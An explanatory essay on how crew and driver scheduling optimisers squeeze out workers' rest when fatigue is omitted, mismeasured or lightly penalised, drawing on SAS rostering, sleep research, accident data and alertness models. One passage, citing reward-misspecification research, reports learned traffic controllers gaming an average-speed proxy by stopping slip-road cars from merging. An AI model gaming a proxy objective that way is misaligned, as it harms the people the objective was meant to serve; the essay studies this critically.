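# When optimisers treat human operators' physiological limits as soft constraints

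## How scheduling software represents the people it schedules

Scheduling software assigns cabin crew to aircraft and parcels to drivers, and sets when each shift starts and how long it lasts. Airlines, hauliers and warehouses use it because even a few hundred people and a few thousand tasks allow more combinations than anyone could check by hand. Its core is an optimiser, which searches many possible plans for the one that scores best on a stated measure, usually cost. The people being scheduled need sleep, and a planner can write that need into the problem as a rule, include it as a penalty in the score, or leave it out.

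SAS, the Scandinavian airline, planned its crews' work a month at a time with software from Carmen Systems, a Gothenburg company. The schedules normally had to respect government rules and a union agreement. For one run in the master's thesis *Using a More Fine-Grained Cost-Function for Crew Rostering at SAS* (2006), Anders Musikka deliberately switched off every work rule, keeping only the conditions that nobody could do two things at once and that each activity had to start where the person's previous one had ended. The optimiser produced a schedule in which crew worked about 17 hours a day.

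Nobody flew this schedule, which had 17-hour days and was made with the rules turned off. To find out which rules actually shaped the schedules, Musikka then turned them back on and listed the ones this schedule broke. If even 17-hour days didn't break a rule, it probably made little difference in ordinary planning. One of the broken rules capped duty at 270 points in any 168 hours, with six points for each hour of daytime work and extra for nights and landings. At 17 hours a day, a crew member passes 270 points on the third day, even without the points for landings.

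Musikka does not explain why the figure came out at 17, but other details in the thesis suggest a reason. SAS's short-haul aircraft made their first flight around 06:00 and their last around 23:00, a span of 17 hours. By default, the software built each person's schedule forward in time by adding the nearest piece of work that the person could legally take. Without the rest rules, it could keep adding the next available piece of work, so the crew's day probably grew to match the aircraft's.

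### Two drivers and three routes

In a much smaller problem with all the same parts, a delivery firm has two drivers, Karin and Olle, and three routes that start and end at the depot. North runs from 05:00 to 11:00, East from 11:00 to 16:00, and South from 16:00 to 20:00. The firm pays €20 for each hour of driving and €100 for each van it sends out.

What the optimiser is free to set are the *decision variables*. Here there are six, one for each combination of driver and route, equal to 1 if that driver takes that route and 0 if not. The *objective* is the quantity to minimise: €100 times the number of vans plus €20 times the hours driven. Every route must have exactly one driver, and that is a *hard constraint*, a condition every acceptable plan must meet whatever it costs. Eight plans meet it, or four if it makes no difference which driver is which. (The last two columns matter once the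 firm adds a limit on hours.)

| One driver takes | The other takes | Longest driving day | Cost | Cost with €15 penalty | Cost with €25 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, East, South | nothing | 15 hours | €400 | €475 | €525 |
| North, East | South | 11 hours | €500 | €515 | €525 |
| North, South | East | 10 hours | €500 | €500 | €500 |
| East, South | North | 9 hours | €500 | €500 | €500 |

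The routes take 15 hours in total under every plan, so wages are always €300 and only the cost of the vans differs. The optimiser therefore returns the plan in the top row, in which one driver works from 05:00 to 20:00 and the other stays at home. This plan meets the software's specification. No cost or constraint refers to tiredness, so it has no value in this problem, not even a low one.

Now suppose the firm limits driving to ten hours. As a hard constraint, the limit rules out the top two rows and raises the bill to €500. (An eight-hour limit would rule out all four and make the problem infeasible.) As a *soft constraint*, the limit can be exceeded, but the firm adds a *penalty* to the cost for each hour over ten. At €15 an hour, the 15-hour day costs €475 and is still the cheapest option. At €25 it costs €525, so the software no longer chooses it. The choice changes at €20, which is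 the €100 saved on a van divided by the five excess hours and isn't based on anything about the human body.

Commercial products offer the same choice. Google's *Class Vehicle.Types.DurationLimit*, part of the documentation for its route-planning service, lets a customer set either a hard maximum for a route's duration or a soft one, with a cost that grows in proportion to the excess time or to its square. The worked example in Google's *Cost model* is a van that collects dogs for a daycare business. The driver costs $27 an hour, including during breaks, and the dogs' air conditioning costs $2.50 per hour on the road. On the example's prices alone, a break adds cost and brings no benefit. A teaching example is little evidence of how real customers use the service, but it does show that the model can represent a driver as only a wage if nobody adds limits for the driver.

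SAS's problem was set up a little differently. Carmen's software first generated several candidate schedules for each crew member, checking the whole schedule against the rules each time it added a piece of work. A solver then picked one candidate per person so that the flights were crewed at the lowest total cost. The solver's input represented each crew member as a handful of columns, one per candidate schedule, with zeros and ones marking which work the schedule covered and a single cost figure for each column. Rest could therefore affect the outcome only through the rule check or the cost figure.

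Musikka's run removed all the rest rules from the legality check. SAS's cost function was large and, in Musikka's view, hard to understand. It included a penalty for "too much rest", which planners could defend by arguing that one person's surplus may be another's shortage. Without the rest rules, such a penalty could only have favoured longer working days.

### Why the missing quantity gets squeezed

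In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of the result behind the 15-hour day. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, all of which draw on limited resources, but the objective includes only some of them. If the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. For example, if the objective omits rest and a plan leaves some rest above the minimum, the optimiser can improve the score by cutting a little rest and spending the freed time on something the objective does count, so that plan cannot be final.

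How bad this is depends on how low the minimum is, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. In the SAS run, the timetable seems to have set the minimum because few short-haul flights left at night, but a warehouse that runs around the clock has no such limit.

The result also depends on the omitted variable competing with those in the objective. The computer scientist Stuart Russell popularised the informal version of the claim in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), writing that an optimiser will "often" set the variables missing from its objective to extreme values. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, objects that this is not obvious in general, because if the objective calls only for ordinary values of the variables it includes, the rest of the world may stay ordinary too. That seems right, and it applies to rosters. A firm with one short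 route per driver could leave fatigue out of its software for years without hurting anyone, but the omission becomes a risk when tighter schedules save money.

*Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026), a survey of research on factory work, describes a "worker-as-resource assumption", under which a scheduling model gives each person a fixed rate of work and treats any variation as noise. Models that do include fatigue mostly reduce it to a fixed threshold or a population average. The survey's core pool is 39 papers from the open literature, so it can't establish what companies use privately. Researchers do study fatigue in scheduling, and *Fatigue, personnel scheduling and operations* (Xu and Hall, 2021) reviews that work.

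### Left out, badly measured, or priced too low

The simplest mistake is to leave the limit out, and the top row of the table shows the effect. Couriers' delivery deadlines are a later example, to the extent that a company computes them from the parcel's journey and ignores the courier's condition.

Software can also represent a limit with a poor proxy, a measurable quantity that tracks it badly. The firm's ten-hour cap is a poor proxy for fatigue because it counts only driving. Pairing North with South satisfies the cap with ten hours of driving, but a five-hour gap between trips stretches the day from 05:00 to 20:00. Pairing East with South gives nine hours starting at 11:00. Both plans cost €500, so the optimiser does not favour the gentler one.

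Musikka found the same weakness in the real rules. Swedish rules gave crew access to a suitable place to sleep for at least eight hours before each working day, but this did not guarantee that they slept. Someone who has gone to bed at 23:30 for several nights will struggle to fall asleep at 21:00 before a 05:00 shift. Airline hours rules generally, which count duty and the opportunity to rest, are the main later case of a poor proxy.

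A planner may also measure a limit well but penalise breaches too lightly, as with the €15 penalty. Musikka used a similar penalty, scoring each working period for how heavy it was and adding about 0.2 per point. Musikka kept the penalty small so that it would not steer the search too far from reducing other costs. Nobody could say whether it was too small, because nobody knew whether the points matched what crews felt. Musikka did see a danger in relying on penalties at all, since they can give a few people very bad schedules if that improves many others, so the experiment also put a hard cap on each person's total.

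Two later cases concern how heavily to weigh workers' physical limits against other goals. The dispute over work pace at Amazon's warehouses is partly about whether the risk of injury was given too little weight relative to output. In aviation, Müllern-Aspegren, Karlsson and Klemets (2017), in *Adding Human Physiology to the Airline Crew Scheduling Process*, proposed including a weight for fatigue in the scheduling software. The schedules then depend heavily on whether that weight is right.

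There is a little evidence from AI research on which of these mistakes is worst. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained learning systems on nine deliberately flawed objectives in four simulations. Four of the objectives measured the right things but weighted them wrongly, and the true score dropped in one of those cases. Another four measured the wrong things, which in their scheme includes leaving one out, and the true score dropped in three. In a traffic simulation, for example, they replaced commuting time with average speed. The larger models learned to stop cars on the slip road from merging, so traffic on the main road sped up while the people on the slip road were stuck.

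I would not rely on this as evidence that a wrong penalty is the mildest error, and neither should a planner, because the sample is tiny and one of the apparently harmless cases became harmful when training ran longer. In the two-driver firm, lowering the penalty from €25 to €15 is enough to bring back the 15-hour day.

Including a fatigue term in a scheduler's objective does not guarantee that operators are protected either. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report an objection by Neth that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only objectives that left something out. Cross and colleagues therefore studied objectives that respond to every attribute, and found conditions under which some of these still end in disaster. Their result shows that such failures are possible, but a planner cannot use it to estimate how likely a given fatigue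 term is to fail.

However, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, point out that most known cases of flawed objectives were benign and that designers could typically fix them by changing the objective. The 17-hour schedule fits that description, since turning the rules back on eliminated it. But such a repair requires someone who sees the schedule, has the authority to change the settings, and wants to change them.

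### Solver, managers, company

When a schedule is too demanding, "the algorithm did it" can mean several things, and sometimes it is close to literally true. With the ten-hour cap in place, the solver may return the split day from 05:00 to 20:00 even though an easier plan costs the same. Nobody at the firm chose the split day, which resulted from the order in which the solver searched. At SAS, too, changes to the rules did not always have the expected effect, and checking required a full optimisation run of around ten hours.

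More often, a person chose the setting. Boeing's slides on crew rostering (2024) define the "best solution" by the planner's input, such as 12 hours of rest after a trip, an equal division of the workload, and buffers around rest. Slides from Chalmers, the technical university in Gothenburg, show a nine-hour maximum duty written in a few lines of Carmen's rule language, and users can change such rules whenever they like. SAS has advertised for a *Crew Schedule Optimizer*, a person whose job includes handling the "intricate balance" between productivity, crew wellbeing, safety and compliance. If the dispatcher in the two-driver firm types 15 where 25 would have prevented the long day, the solver is carrying out the dispatcher's decision.

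A company can push people hard without changing the software. If it dismisses Olle, no plan can cover all three routes under the ten-hour cap, so the company has to drop a route or loosen the cap, and the dispatcher has to deal with a problem someone else created. Airlines were under this sort of pressure when Musikka wrote. INFORMS's *Problem Solving in Airline Operations* (2005) describes carriers struggling to return to profit, and lists crew, aircraft and gates among the "scarce and expensive resources" that optimisation could use better.

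Competition had led airlines to cut crew costs, usually by employing fewer people. Musikka reports that this increased the workload at SAS, especially for cabin crew. Planners often scheduled full-time staff for as much work as the government's points system allowed. A rather large share of the cabin crew was off sick at the time, and some people suspected the workload was the cause, though Musikka offers that only as speculation.

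## What fatigue and repeated strain do to people

Musikka could report only a suspicion that heavy workloads were making SAS's cabin crew ill. Sleep researchers have measured the effects of long and badly timed waking hours by keeping volunteers awake in laboratories, and epidemiologists have counted accidents and illnesses among people who work such hours. Anyone writing a bodily limit into a scheduler needs to know whether each harm starts at a threshold or grows gradually, whether rest undoes it, how much it varies between people, and whether the person affected can tell. A hard ten-hour cap is easiest to defend if the eleventh hour is far more dangerous than the tenth, but with fatigue it is usually only a little more dangerous.

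### Sleep pressure and the body clock

In 1982 the sleep researcher Alexander Borbély proposed that two processes together govern sleep. Sleep pressure builds up while a person is awake and falls during sleep. The circadian rhythm, the body's roughly 24-hour clock, makes it easier to stay awake at some hours than at others. Serge Daan, Domien Beersma and Borbély turned the idea into a full set of equations in 1984. Skeldon and Dijk (2025), in *The complexity and commonness of the two-process model of sleep regulation*, note that all current models for managing fatigue at work build on these two processes to some degree.

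While a person is awake, sleep pressure S climbs towards a ceiling of 1:

S after t hours awake = 1 − (1 − S on waking) × e^(−t/18.2)

During sleep it falls towards zero, and faster:

S after t hours asleep = (S at bedtime) × e^(−t/4.2)

Sleep starts when S reaches an upper threshold and ends when S has dropped to a lower one. Both thresholds move with the body clock:

upper threshold = 0.67 + 0.12 × C
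lower threshold = 0.17 + 0.12 × C

Here C is a wave that swings between 1 and −1 once a day. In Borbély's 1982 version, the drive to stay awake peaked at 16:00, so a simple wave has its low point at 04:00. With these values, an undisturbed person sleeps from about 23:30 to 07:30.

Suppose Karin, one of the delivery firm's two drivers, takes on a night run from 22:00 to 06:00. On the first day Karin gets up at 07:30 as usual, doesn't nap, and goes to bed at 08:00 the next morning. The equations give the following values.

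| Time | What Karin is doing | Sleep pressure | Upper threshold | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 07:30 | getting up | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.50 |
| 16:00 | at home | 0.44 | 0.79 | −0.35 |
| 22:00 | starting the run | 0.59 | 0.67 | −0.08 |
| 23:30 | driving | 0.63 | 0.62 | about 0 |
| 04:00 | driving | 0.71 | 0.55 | +0.16 |
| 06:00 | finishing the run | 0.74 | 0.57 | +0.17 |
| 08:00 | going to bed | 0.77 | 0.61 | +0.16 |

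The last column is a rough measure of sleepiness. *Treatise on an alternative perspective on the two-process model of sleep regulation* explains that Borbély used the distance between the two curves in the same way. Sleep pressure passes the threshold at Karin's normal bedtime, and staying awake takes effort after that. The gap is widest at about 06:00, when the run is over but Karin still has to get home.

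Karin then sleeps for less than five hours. Sleep pressure falls quickly, but the lower threshold rises through the morning, and Karin wakes when the two meet at about 12:45. Sleep pressure is then 0.25, compared with 0.10 on waking the day before. Real night workers sleep a little longer. *Working hours and health* describes a field study that recorded people's sleep at home and found that they slept about 5.5 hours around night and early-morning shifts, and more than two hours longer around day work.

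*Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model* (Dijk, 2026) reports that forty years of experiments have confirmed the core of the model and changed several of its details. The body clock's push towards wakefulness is strongest at about 22:00, not in the afternoon, and weakest at around 05:00 to 06:00. The start of Karin's run is therefore probably easier than the table suggests, and the decline after it is probably steeper. The late peak also helps explain why Musikka's crew members struggled to fall asleep at 21:00 before a 05:00 start.

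The effect of time awake also depends on the body clock. In one experiment that Dijk describes, volunteers lived on a day of almost 43 hours so that researchers could test every combination of time awake and body-clock time. At 22:00, people who had been awake for 25 hours were only slightly worse than usual on a symbol-matching test. At 06:00, people who had been awake for 20 to 25 hours did very badly, while those who had got up five to ten hours earlier did fairly well. A rule would need to include both hours awake and body-clock time to distinguish the group that did very badly from the other two.

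*Optimization of light exposure and sleep schedule for circadian rhythm entrainment* traces the time constants of 18.2 and 4.2 hours to a study of eight healthy people, and Dijk reports later estimates of the second as low as 2.2 hours. At 4.2 hours, a six-hour sleep removes 76% of sleep pressure and an eight-hour sleep removes 85%. At 2.2 hours, they remove 93% and 97%. An optimiser that scored rest by this formula would assign only a small penalty to cutting the last two hours of an eight-hour night.

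### One long day, and two weeks of short nights

In *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment*, Dawson and Reid (1997) compared the effects of fatigue with those of alcohol, which the public already understood. They gave people the same hand-eye coordination test after long periods awake and after measured doses of alcohol. About 18 hours awake impaired performance as much as a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05%, the drink-driving limit in Australia.

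Williamson, Feyer and colleagues (2000), in *Development of Measures of Fatigue*, repeated the comparison with eight tests. Their 39 volunteers, 20 of them long-haul truck drivers, stayed awake for 28 hours on one occasion and on another drank enough to reach a blood alcohol level of about 0.1%. On most of the tests, they performed as badly after 17 to 19 hours awake as they did at 0.05%, and as badly after 18 to 20 hours as at 0.1%. A crew member on the 17-hour days of the SAS run would have been in that range by the end of every shift.

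This is only loose evidence for an 18-hour limit. Sleep loss had no effect on two of the eight tests, visual search and logical reasoning. The averages also leave out volunteers whose scores never fell to the alcohol benchmark in the hours analysed, who were the majority on some measures of accuracy. Everyone got up at about the same time, so the 18th hour awake always came late in the evening, and the design can't fully separate the effects of time awake from those of the body clock.

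Other laboratories put the crossing point elsewhere. Lamond and Dawson ran a similar comparison in 1999 with 22 people aged 19 to 26. According to soon.works' *Is 17 Hours Awake Really Like Being Legally Drunk?*, their volunteers reached the equivalent of a 0.10% blood alcohol concentration after 20 to 25 hours awake, depending on the task. In *Qualitative similarities in cognitive impairment associated with 24 h of sustained wakefulness*, Falleti, Maruff and colleagues (2003) objected that earlier comparisons had neglected the effect of practice on test scores and had used an unsuitable statistic to measure the change. The 0.05% limit is also a threshold that legislators chose on a rising curve of crash risk, so converting hours awake into alcohol equivalents doesn't show where a natural threshold might be.

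Few people work for 28 hours straight, but many sleep six hours a night for weeks. In 2003 Hans Van Dongen and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published an experiment on 48 healthy adults. Some spent eight, six or four hours in bed each night for 14 nights, and others went three nights without sleep. In the six-hour and four-hour groups, attention and memory kept getting worse throughout the two weeks. *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, from soon.works, points out that the six-hour group became as impaired as people who had missed one night of sleep, although accounts of the experiment often claim it was two. Only the four-hour group became as impaired as people who had missed two nights.

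The participants mostly did not notice their decline. Their ratings of their own sleepiness rose in the first days and then hardly changed, while their performance kept falling. The ratings did not differ significantly between people on six hours of sleep and people on four.

Van Dongen's group also found something close to a threshold. Across all the conditions, lapses of attention rose almost in proportion to the total hours that people had spent awake beyond 15.84 a day, which leaves about eight hours for sleep. The delivery firm's penalty for long days also rises with the hours above a limit, but it resets each day, whereas the excess hours awake accumulate. Someone who spends six hours a night in bed is awake for at least 18 hours a day, just over two hours too many, and after 14 days the excess comes to about 30 hours.

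Whether the decline continues indefinitely is less certain. In *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003), Belenky and colleagues gave 66 volunteers three, five, seven or nine hours in bed a night for a week. The three-hour group got steadily worse. The five-hour and seven-hour groups slowed down and then seemed to settle at the lower speed, which suggests that people may partly adapt to moderately short sleep. But a week may have been too short to show a slower decline.

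The two-process model doesn't predict most of the decline in performance over repeated short nights. Researchers usually estimate sleep pressure from slow brain waves during sleep. After seven six-hour nights, these waves were only about 6% stronger than normal, close to the model's prediction. They level off within a few nights, but Dijk reports that waking performance keeps getting worse in the same kind of experiment. An employer who checked only the brain waves would wrongly conclude that staff had adapted to the short nights.

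Recovery is uneven in the same way. In *Neurobehavioral dynamics following chronic sleep restriction* (2010), Banks and colleagues studied 159 adults. Most spent four hours in bed each night for five nights, then had one recovery night of zero to ten hours. A control group had ten hours in bed every night. *Dynamics of recovery sleep from chronic sleep restriction* summarises the study as showing that a longer recovery night improved people's ability to stay awake and their speed at mental work, but that sustained attention, mood and felt sleepiness did not follow the same pattern. By contrast, *Changes in sleep architecture during recurrent cycles of sleep restriction* found that young adults' sleep stages returned to normal after one or two eight-hour nights.

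Another laboratory experiment, in which people repeatedly stayed awake for long stretches, shows that people can seem rested without having fully recovered. Ten hours in bed returned their attention to normal for the first several hours after they got up, even when they had lost a lot of sleep over the preceding weeks. After that, their attention deteriorated much faster than in people without the accumulated sleep loss, especially at night. A supervisor who checked on such a worker at the start of a night shift would therefore see nothing wrong.

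### How much people differ

An average curve is a weak basis for a limit if individuals are far from it. Van Dongen and three colleagues (2004) kept 21 healthy adults awake for 36 hours three times, at least two weeks apart. The adults spent 12 hours a night in bed for a week before two of the sessions, and six hours a night for a week before the other. If the differences between people came from chance or recent sleep, those differences should have changed from one session to the next.

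Differences between individuals were mostly stable across the two well-rested sessions, accounting for 68% of the variation in lapses of attention and about 90% of the variation in rated sleepiness. The typical spread between people was also large, about 17 lapses in a 20-minute test. Age, sex, usual sleep length and personality did not generally predict who would cope, but everyone in the sample was healthy and under 40, so the experiment was unlikely to detect an effect of ageing. Dijk notes that sleeping at the wrong time of day disrupts older people's sleep considerably more than young people's.

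The people who felt sleepiest were not reliably the ones who performed worst. Self-rated fatigue, mental processing and sustained attention formed three separate groups of results, and a volunteer could do well on one and badly on another. This undermines the common safeguard of letting workers decline a shift when they feel unfit, because some who ought to decline will feel fine. It also means that a limit that protects the average driver will leave a predictable minority in danger, while one strict enough to protect them will restrict many people who could have carried on safely.

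### Accidents on long shifts and successive nights

Laboratory tests measure lapses and reaction times, but employers and regulators mainly care about injuries. The standard figures come from *Shift work, safety and productivity* (Simon Folkard and Philip Tucker, 2003), which pooled studies of industrial accidents. Risk was about 30% higher on night shifts than on morning shifts. It also rose with time on shift, slowly at first and then steeply, and in the twelfth hour it was more than double the average for the first eight hours.

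The risk of an incident also rises over consecutive shifts. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* describes an analysis of five studies in which the risk was 2% higher on the second consecutive day shift than on the first, 7% higher on the third and 17% higher on the fourth. For consecutive night shifts, Folkard and Tucker found increases of 6%, 17% and 36%.

The two-process equations don't predict this. If Karin repeats the night run, her sleep pressure at 06:00 is 0.71 on the second night, slightly lower than the 0.74 of the first, because she has been awake for 17 hours instead of 22 and a half. The third and fourth nights are almost identical to the second. A planner who relied on this formula alone would see no reason to break up a long run of nights. The likely explanation for the mismatch is that short sleep causes losses that build up from day to day, as the experiments show, and the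 equations don't carry those losses forward.

Accident statistics are hard to compare across shifts because night staff often do different work from day staff, have fewer supervisors around, and may not report minor injuries at 04:00. The pooled figures also come from only a handful of studies, so the direction of the difference between 17% and 36% is more reliable than its size. The link between fatigue and harm is even harder to establish in hospitals. *Safe limits on work hours for the nursing profession* cites Canadian data in which one hospital stay in 17 involved at least one harmful event, but it can only suggest that staff fatigue may explain some of these events.

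All of these curves change gradually, with no sharp threshold. The fourth night is worse than the third, which is worse than the second, but a rule has to set a limit somewhere. The review *How to schedule night shift work in order to reduce health and safety risks* recommends at most three night shifts in a row, shifts of no more than nine hours and at least 11 hours between them. Those limits are sensible, but a planner should not infer from a ban on the fourth night that the third is safe.

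### Backs, heat and hearts

Physical strain differs from sleepiness partly because some of the damage is permanent. A load far too small to break a tendon or spinal disc at once can still open tiny cracks, which grow with repetition unless the tissue repairs itself between loads. Metal fatigues in the same way. In 2005 Sean Gallagher and colleagues tested this process by repeatedly loading sections of human spine from cadavers to imitate lifting. The sections lasted an average of 8,253 cycles with the torso upright, but only 263 with it bent forward by 45 degrees and under the greater force that this posture brings.

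Dead tissue can't heal, so these numbers are not limits for living workers, but the ratio is still informative. One deep lift used up about as much of the spine's life as 31 upright ones, so a cap on the number of movements, like Amazon's repetition limit, is a poor proxy for strain unless it also accounts for force and posture. Discs and tendons have little blood supply and heal slowly, and people's limits vary with age and earlier injuries. Pain comes late, so someone can lift comfortably for months while the damage accumulates.

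Heat comes closest to having a true threshold. Muscles turn most of the energy they use into heat, which the body sheds mainly by sweating. If the body can shed heat as fast as the muscles produce it, core temperature settles at a somewhat higher level. Otherwise it keeps rising for as long as the work continues, and heatstroke can kill within hours. Heatstroke also causes confusion, so people who have it are poor judges of their own condition.

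The position of the threshold depends on how hard people work. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) published a formula for it in 2016:

highest recommended temperature = 56.7 − 11.5 × log₁₀ M

M is the heat the body produces, in watts, and the temperature is an index in °C that combines air temperature, humidity, sunshine and wind. At 300 watts, which is moderate work, the limit is 28.2 °C. At 415 watts it is 26.6 °C. For people who are not used to the heat, a separate formula gives a limit of only 25.0 °C at 300 watts, and getting used to it takes a week or two. People normally protect themselves by slowing down, which lowers M. A fixed hourly target takes that protection away, so the optimisation problem has to consider pace and temperature together.

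Heart disease and stroke take years to develop, and the evidence on them is the most disputed. In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Labour Organization (ILO) estimated that working 55 hours or more a week caused 745,000 deaths in 2016, 398,000 from stroke and 347,000 from heart disease. They based this on studies in which people working those hours had a 35% higher risk of stroke and a 17% higher risk of dying of heart disease than people working 35 to 40 hours.

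The figure of 55 hours is the lower limit of the highest category in the studies, not evidence of a threshold. In the review of stroke behind the estimate, the extra risk was 4% at 41 to 48 hours, 13% at 49 to 54 and 35% at 55 or more, though the 4% increase is compatible with no effect. A gradual increase in risk would produce this pattern when researchers grouped people into three categories.

Mika Kivimäki and colleagues, whose pooled studies had helped to establish the link with stroke, replied in 2020 that the evidence did not support the WHO and ILO's conclusion about heart disease. Their objection is reasonable, because an increase of 17% is small for an observational study. People who work 60 hours a week may also be poorer, smoke more or have more stressful jobs, and researchers often asked about hours only once. The estimate of total deaths applies small increases like this to the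 488 million people who worked such hours, so a modest error in the percentage changes the number of deaths a great deal. The evidence for stroke is stronger but has the same weaknesses.

There is even less evidence on disease from night work. One breast cancer study cited in *How to schedule night shift work* found 1.3 times the normal risk among women who averaged less than 1.2 hours of night work a week, but that group had only 11 cases, and the plausible range ran from half the normal risk to three times it. A planner could not use numbers like these to work out whether the third night in a month matters more than the second.

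Scheduling software can also miss harms that build up slowly. SAS planned a month at a time, and its points system covered the previous 168 hours, but a worn disc or a damaged artery reflects many years of work. A schedule can therefore stay within every limit in every planning period while the damage continues to build up, unless someone gives the optimiser a record of the work each person has already done.

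## Measuring fatigue: hours rules and alertness models

Fatigue can't be measured before anyone has worked the roster, so the optimiser needs a number that software can calculate from the roster alone. The simplest is hours on duty. Some regulators weight the hours so that night work and landings count for more. Some airlines use an alertness model, a formula that predicts sleepiness or performance from sleep and work times. Alertness models draw on far more of the sleep research than hours limits do, but they require sleep times as input, and a roster lists only work times.

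### Hours and duty points

One advantage of an hours limit is that a pilot, a union and a regulator will all get the same answer from it. It can also partly account for the body clock. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary, the US rules for passenger pilots require ten hours of rest before duty, so that pilots have time for eight hours of uninterrupted sleep. The rules cap duty at between nine and 14 hours, depending partly on when the pilot starts.

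The Swedish rules that applied to SAS's crews put such allowances into the unit of measurement. An hour of work scored six points by day and eight at night, Musikka explains, and each landing scored five, although cabin crew got their first two landings free. A pilot who worked ten daytime hours with four landings therefore scored:

10 × 6 + 4 × 5 = 80 points

The limit was 90 points between one night's rest and the next, so this 80-point day was legal. The same ten hours at night came to 100 points, which exceeded the limit. The weekly cap of 270 points allowed three of the 80-point days but not a fourth.

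A night hour scores eight points rather than six, so it counts for a third more, which is close to the 30% higher accident risk that Folkard and Tucker found on night shifts. The points are a poorer measure of the risk from long days, because the twelfth hour scores six points, just like the first, although accidents are much more likely by then. Sleep isn't counted, so a pilot who slept for four hours starts the day on zero points, like one who slept for eight. The limits also applied only to planned work. The rules required the plan to be realistic but didn't define "realistic", and a delay on the day could take a crew past 90.

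### How an alertness model scores a roster

The three-process model adds sleep inertia, the grogginess just after waking, to the two-process model of sleep pressure and the body clock. In *A life of research on everyday sleep(iness)*, Torbjörn Åkerstedt recalls that Simon Folkard suggested they build their own model. They based it on volunteers' ratings of their own sleepiness. The model is now the core of Boeing's alertness model, which airlines use to check rosters. Åkerstedt also remembers contests between modellers to predict the same data. He is not sure who won, and says that possibly all of them think they did.

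The software works through a roster chronologically. It marks the hours of duty and travel, then fills some of the gaps with assumed sleep. From these times it calculates the effects of sleep pressure and the body clock, adds them, and subtracts an amount for the period just after waking. The result is a predicted level of alertness for each moment of the roster.

SAFTE, the model inside the SAFTE-FAST program, represents sleep as a reservoir. Rodrigues, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the root causes of fatigue and associated risk factors*, ran 8,476 rosters of Brazilian aircrew through it. In their equations, a full reservoir holds 2,880 units and a waking person uses half a unit a minute. Twenty-four hours awake therefore uses 720 units, a quarter of the total, and counts as a sleep debt of eight hours. After adjusting for the body clock and sleep inertia, the program gives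 an "effectiveness" score of up to 100%.

Rodrigues and colleagues then added up how far, and for how long, effectiveness was below 77% in the first and last 30 minutes of every flight. They call this total the fatigue hazard area. To turn effectiveness into risk, they used railway data, in which the likelihood of an accident caused by human error was inversely proportional to effectiveness. A fall in effectiveness from 100% to 77% therefore means about 30% more risk. By this measure, crews with 13 night shifts in 30 days had 23% more risk than crews with one.

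Nobody had observed the crews' sleep, however. The standard settings were a bedtime of 23:00, or earlier before an early start, and an hour's journey to work. They also included a nap before a night shift, lasting one hour for someone who had been awake for eight to ten hours and three hours for someone who had been awake for more than 14. When the researchers asked 796 crew members what they did, 46% said they did not nap before night shifts, about a third said they did not go to bed early, and a quarter said they had a two-hour journey.

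The researchers reran four months of rosters for these people with the assumptions corrected. The average fatigue hazard area rose by 43 to 63% without the naps, 35 to 54% without the early bedtimes, and 14 to 21% with the longer journey. The increases for naps and bedtimes are larger than the 23% effect of working 13 nights instead of one, though the percentages measure different things.

Karin's night run for the delivery firm shows how much can depend on one nap. Suppose she gets up at 07:30 and sleeps from 18:00 to 21:00 before starting work. The last column of the table uses the two-process equations. A value above zero means sleep pressure has passed the point where sleep would normally begin.

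| Karin's shift | Hours on duty | Duty points | Sleepiness at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 to 16:00 | 8 | 48 | −0.35 |
| 22:00 to 06:00, after the nap | 8 | 64 | −0.03 |
| 22:00 to 06:00, without the nap | 8 | 64 | +0.17 |

The hours count is the same for all of these shifts. The points score differs between day and night (the 64 assumes that all eight hours count as night work). Only the sleep equations give different results for the two nights, and a planner who doesn't know whether Karin naps can't tell which row applies.

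### Groups and individuals

SAFTE's predictions have matched human-error accidents on railways, reaction tests on working pilots, and tests in a simulated space mission. *Validating and Extending the Three Process Model of Alertness in Airline Operations* (Ingre, Van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2014) tested the three-process model with 136 crew members, who recorded their sleep and sleepiness on an iPhone or similar device while working their normal rosters. The paper also extended the model to estimate the risk of any given level of sleepiness, whether or not it is known when people slept. A probability is more useful here than a single score because people on the same roster differ so much.

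Rodrigues, Furlan and colleagues (2024), in *Aircrew rostering workload patterns and associated fatigue and sleepiness scores*, checked SAFTE-FAST against Brazilian crews' own ratings of fatigue and sleepiness. For 47 of the 263 people with both a roster and a completed questionnaire, the comparison failed because the program estimated that they were asleep while they were filling in the form.

Among the other 216, the correlations between the model's scores and the ratings ranged in strength from 0.17 to 0.32, so the model accounted for between 3% and 10% of the variation between people. According to the researchers' fitted line, crew members who rated their fatigue at six on a seven-point scale got an average score of only about 2.5 from the model. Part of this mismatch comes from the ratings, since people judge their own tiredness badly and a single answer is noisy. Even so, a planner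 could not use such scores to decide whether a particular pilot was fit to fly.

The model was more accurate for group averages. Both the model and the crews showed more fatigue between midnight and 06:00, although the model underestimated it between 18:00 and midnight. The crews' average sleepiness also varied over the day in much the same way as pilots' errors in an earlier study, which counted 1,065 errors in about 155,000 flight hours at a large Brazilian airline. An alertness model may therefore show fairly well which of two roster patterns is more tiring for a few hundred people, but predict any one person's fatigue poorly.

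Crews felt more tired after a week with more duty hours, flights and waits of over an hour between flights. Rodrigues and colleagues suggest that models may not capture the effects of workload well, and they propose caps of 44 duty hours and 15 flights in any 168 hours, plus a cap on flights and long waits combined. Several of them work for aircrew associations, which have an interest in tighter limits. The team that tested the three-process model included employees of SAS and of Jeppesen, which sells crew-scheduling software.

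The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, recommends that airlines manage fatigue either by following fixed limits backed by a general safety management system or by running a dedicated fatigue risk management system. In guidance that both Brazilian studies cite, ICAO advises against relying on an alertness model alone to judge a roster safe. The correlations of 0.3 or less strongly support that advice.

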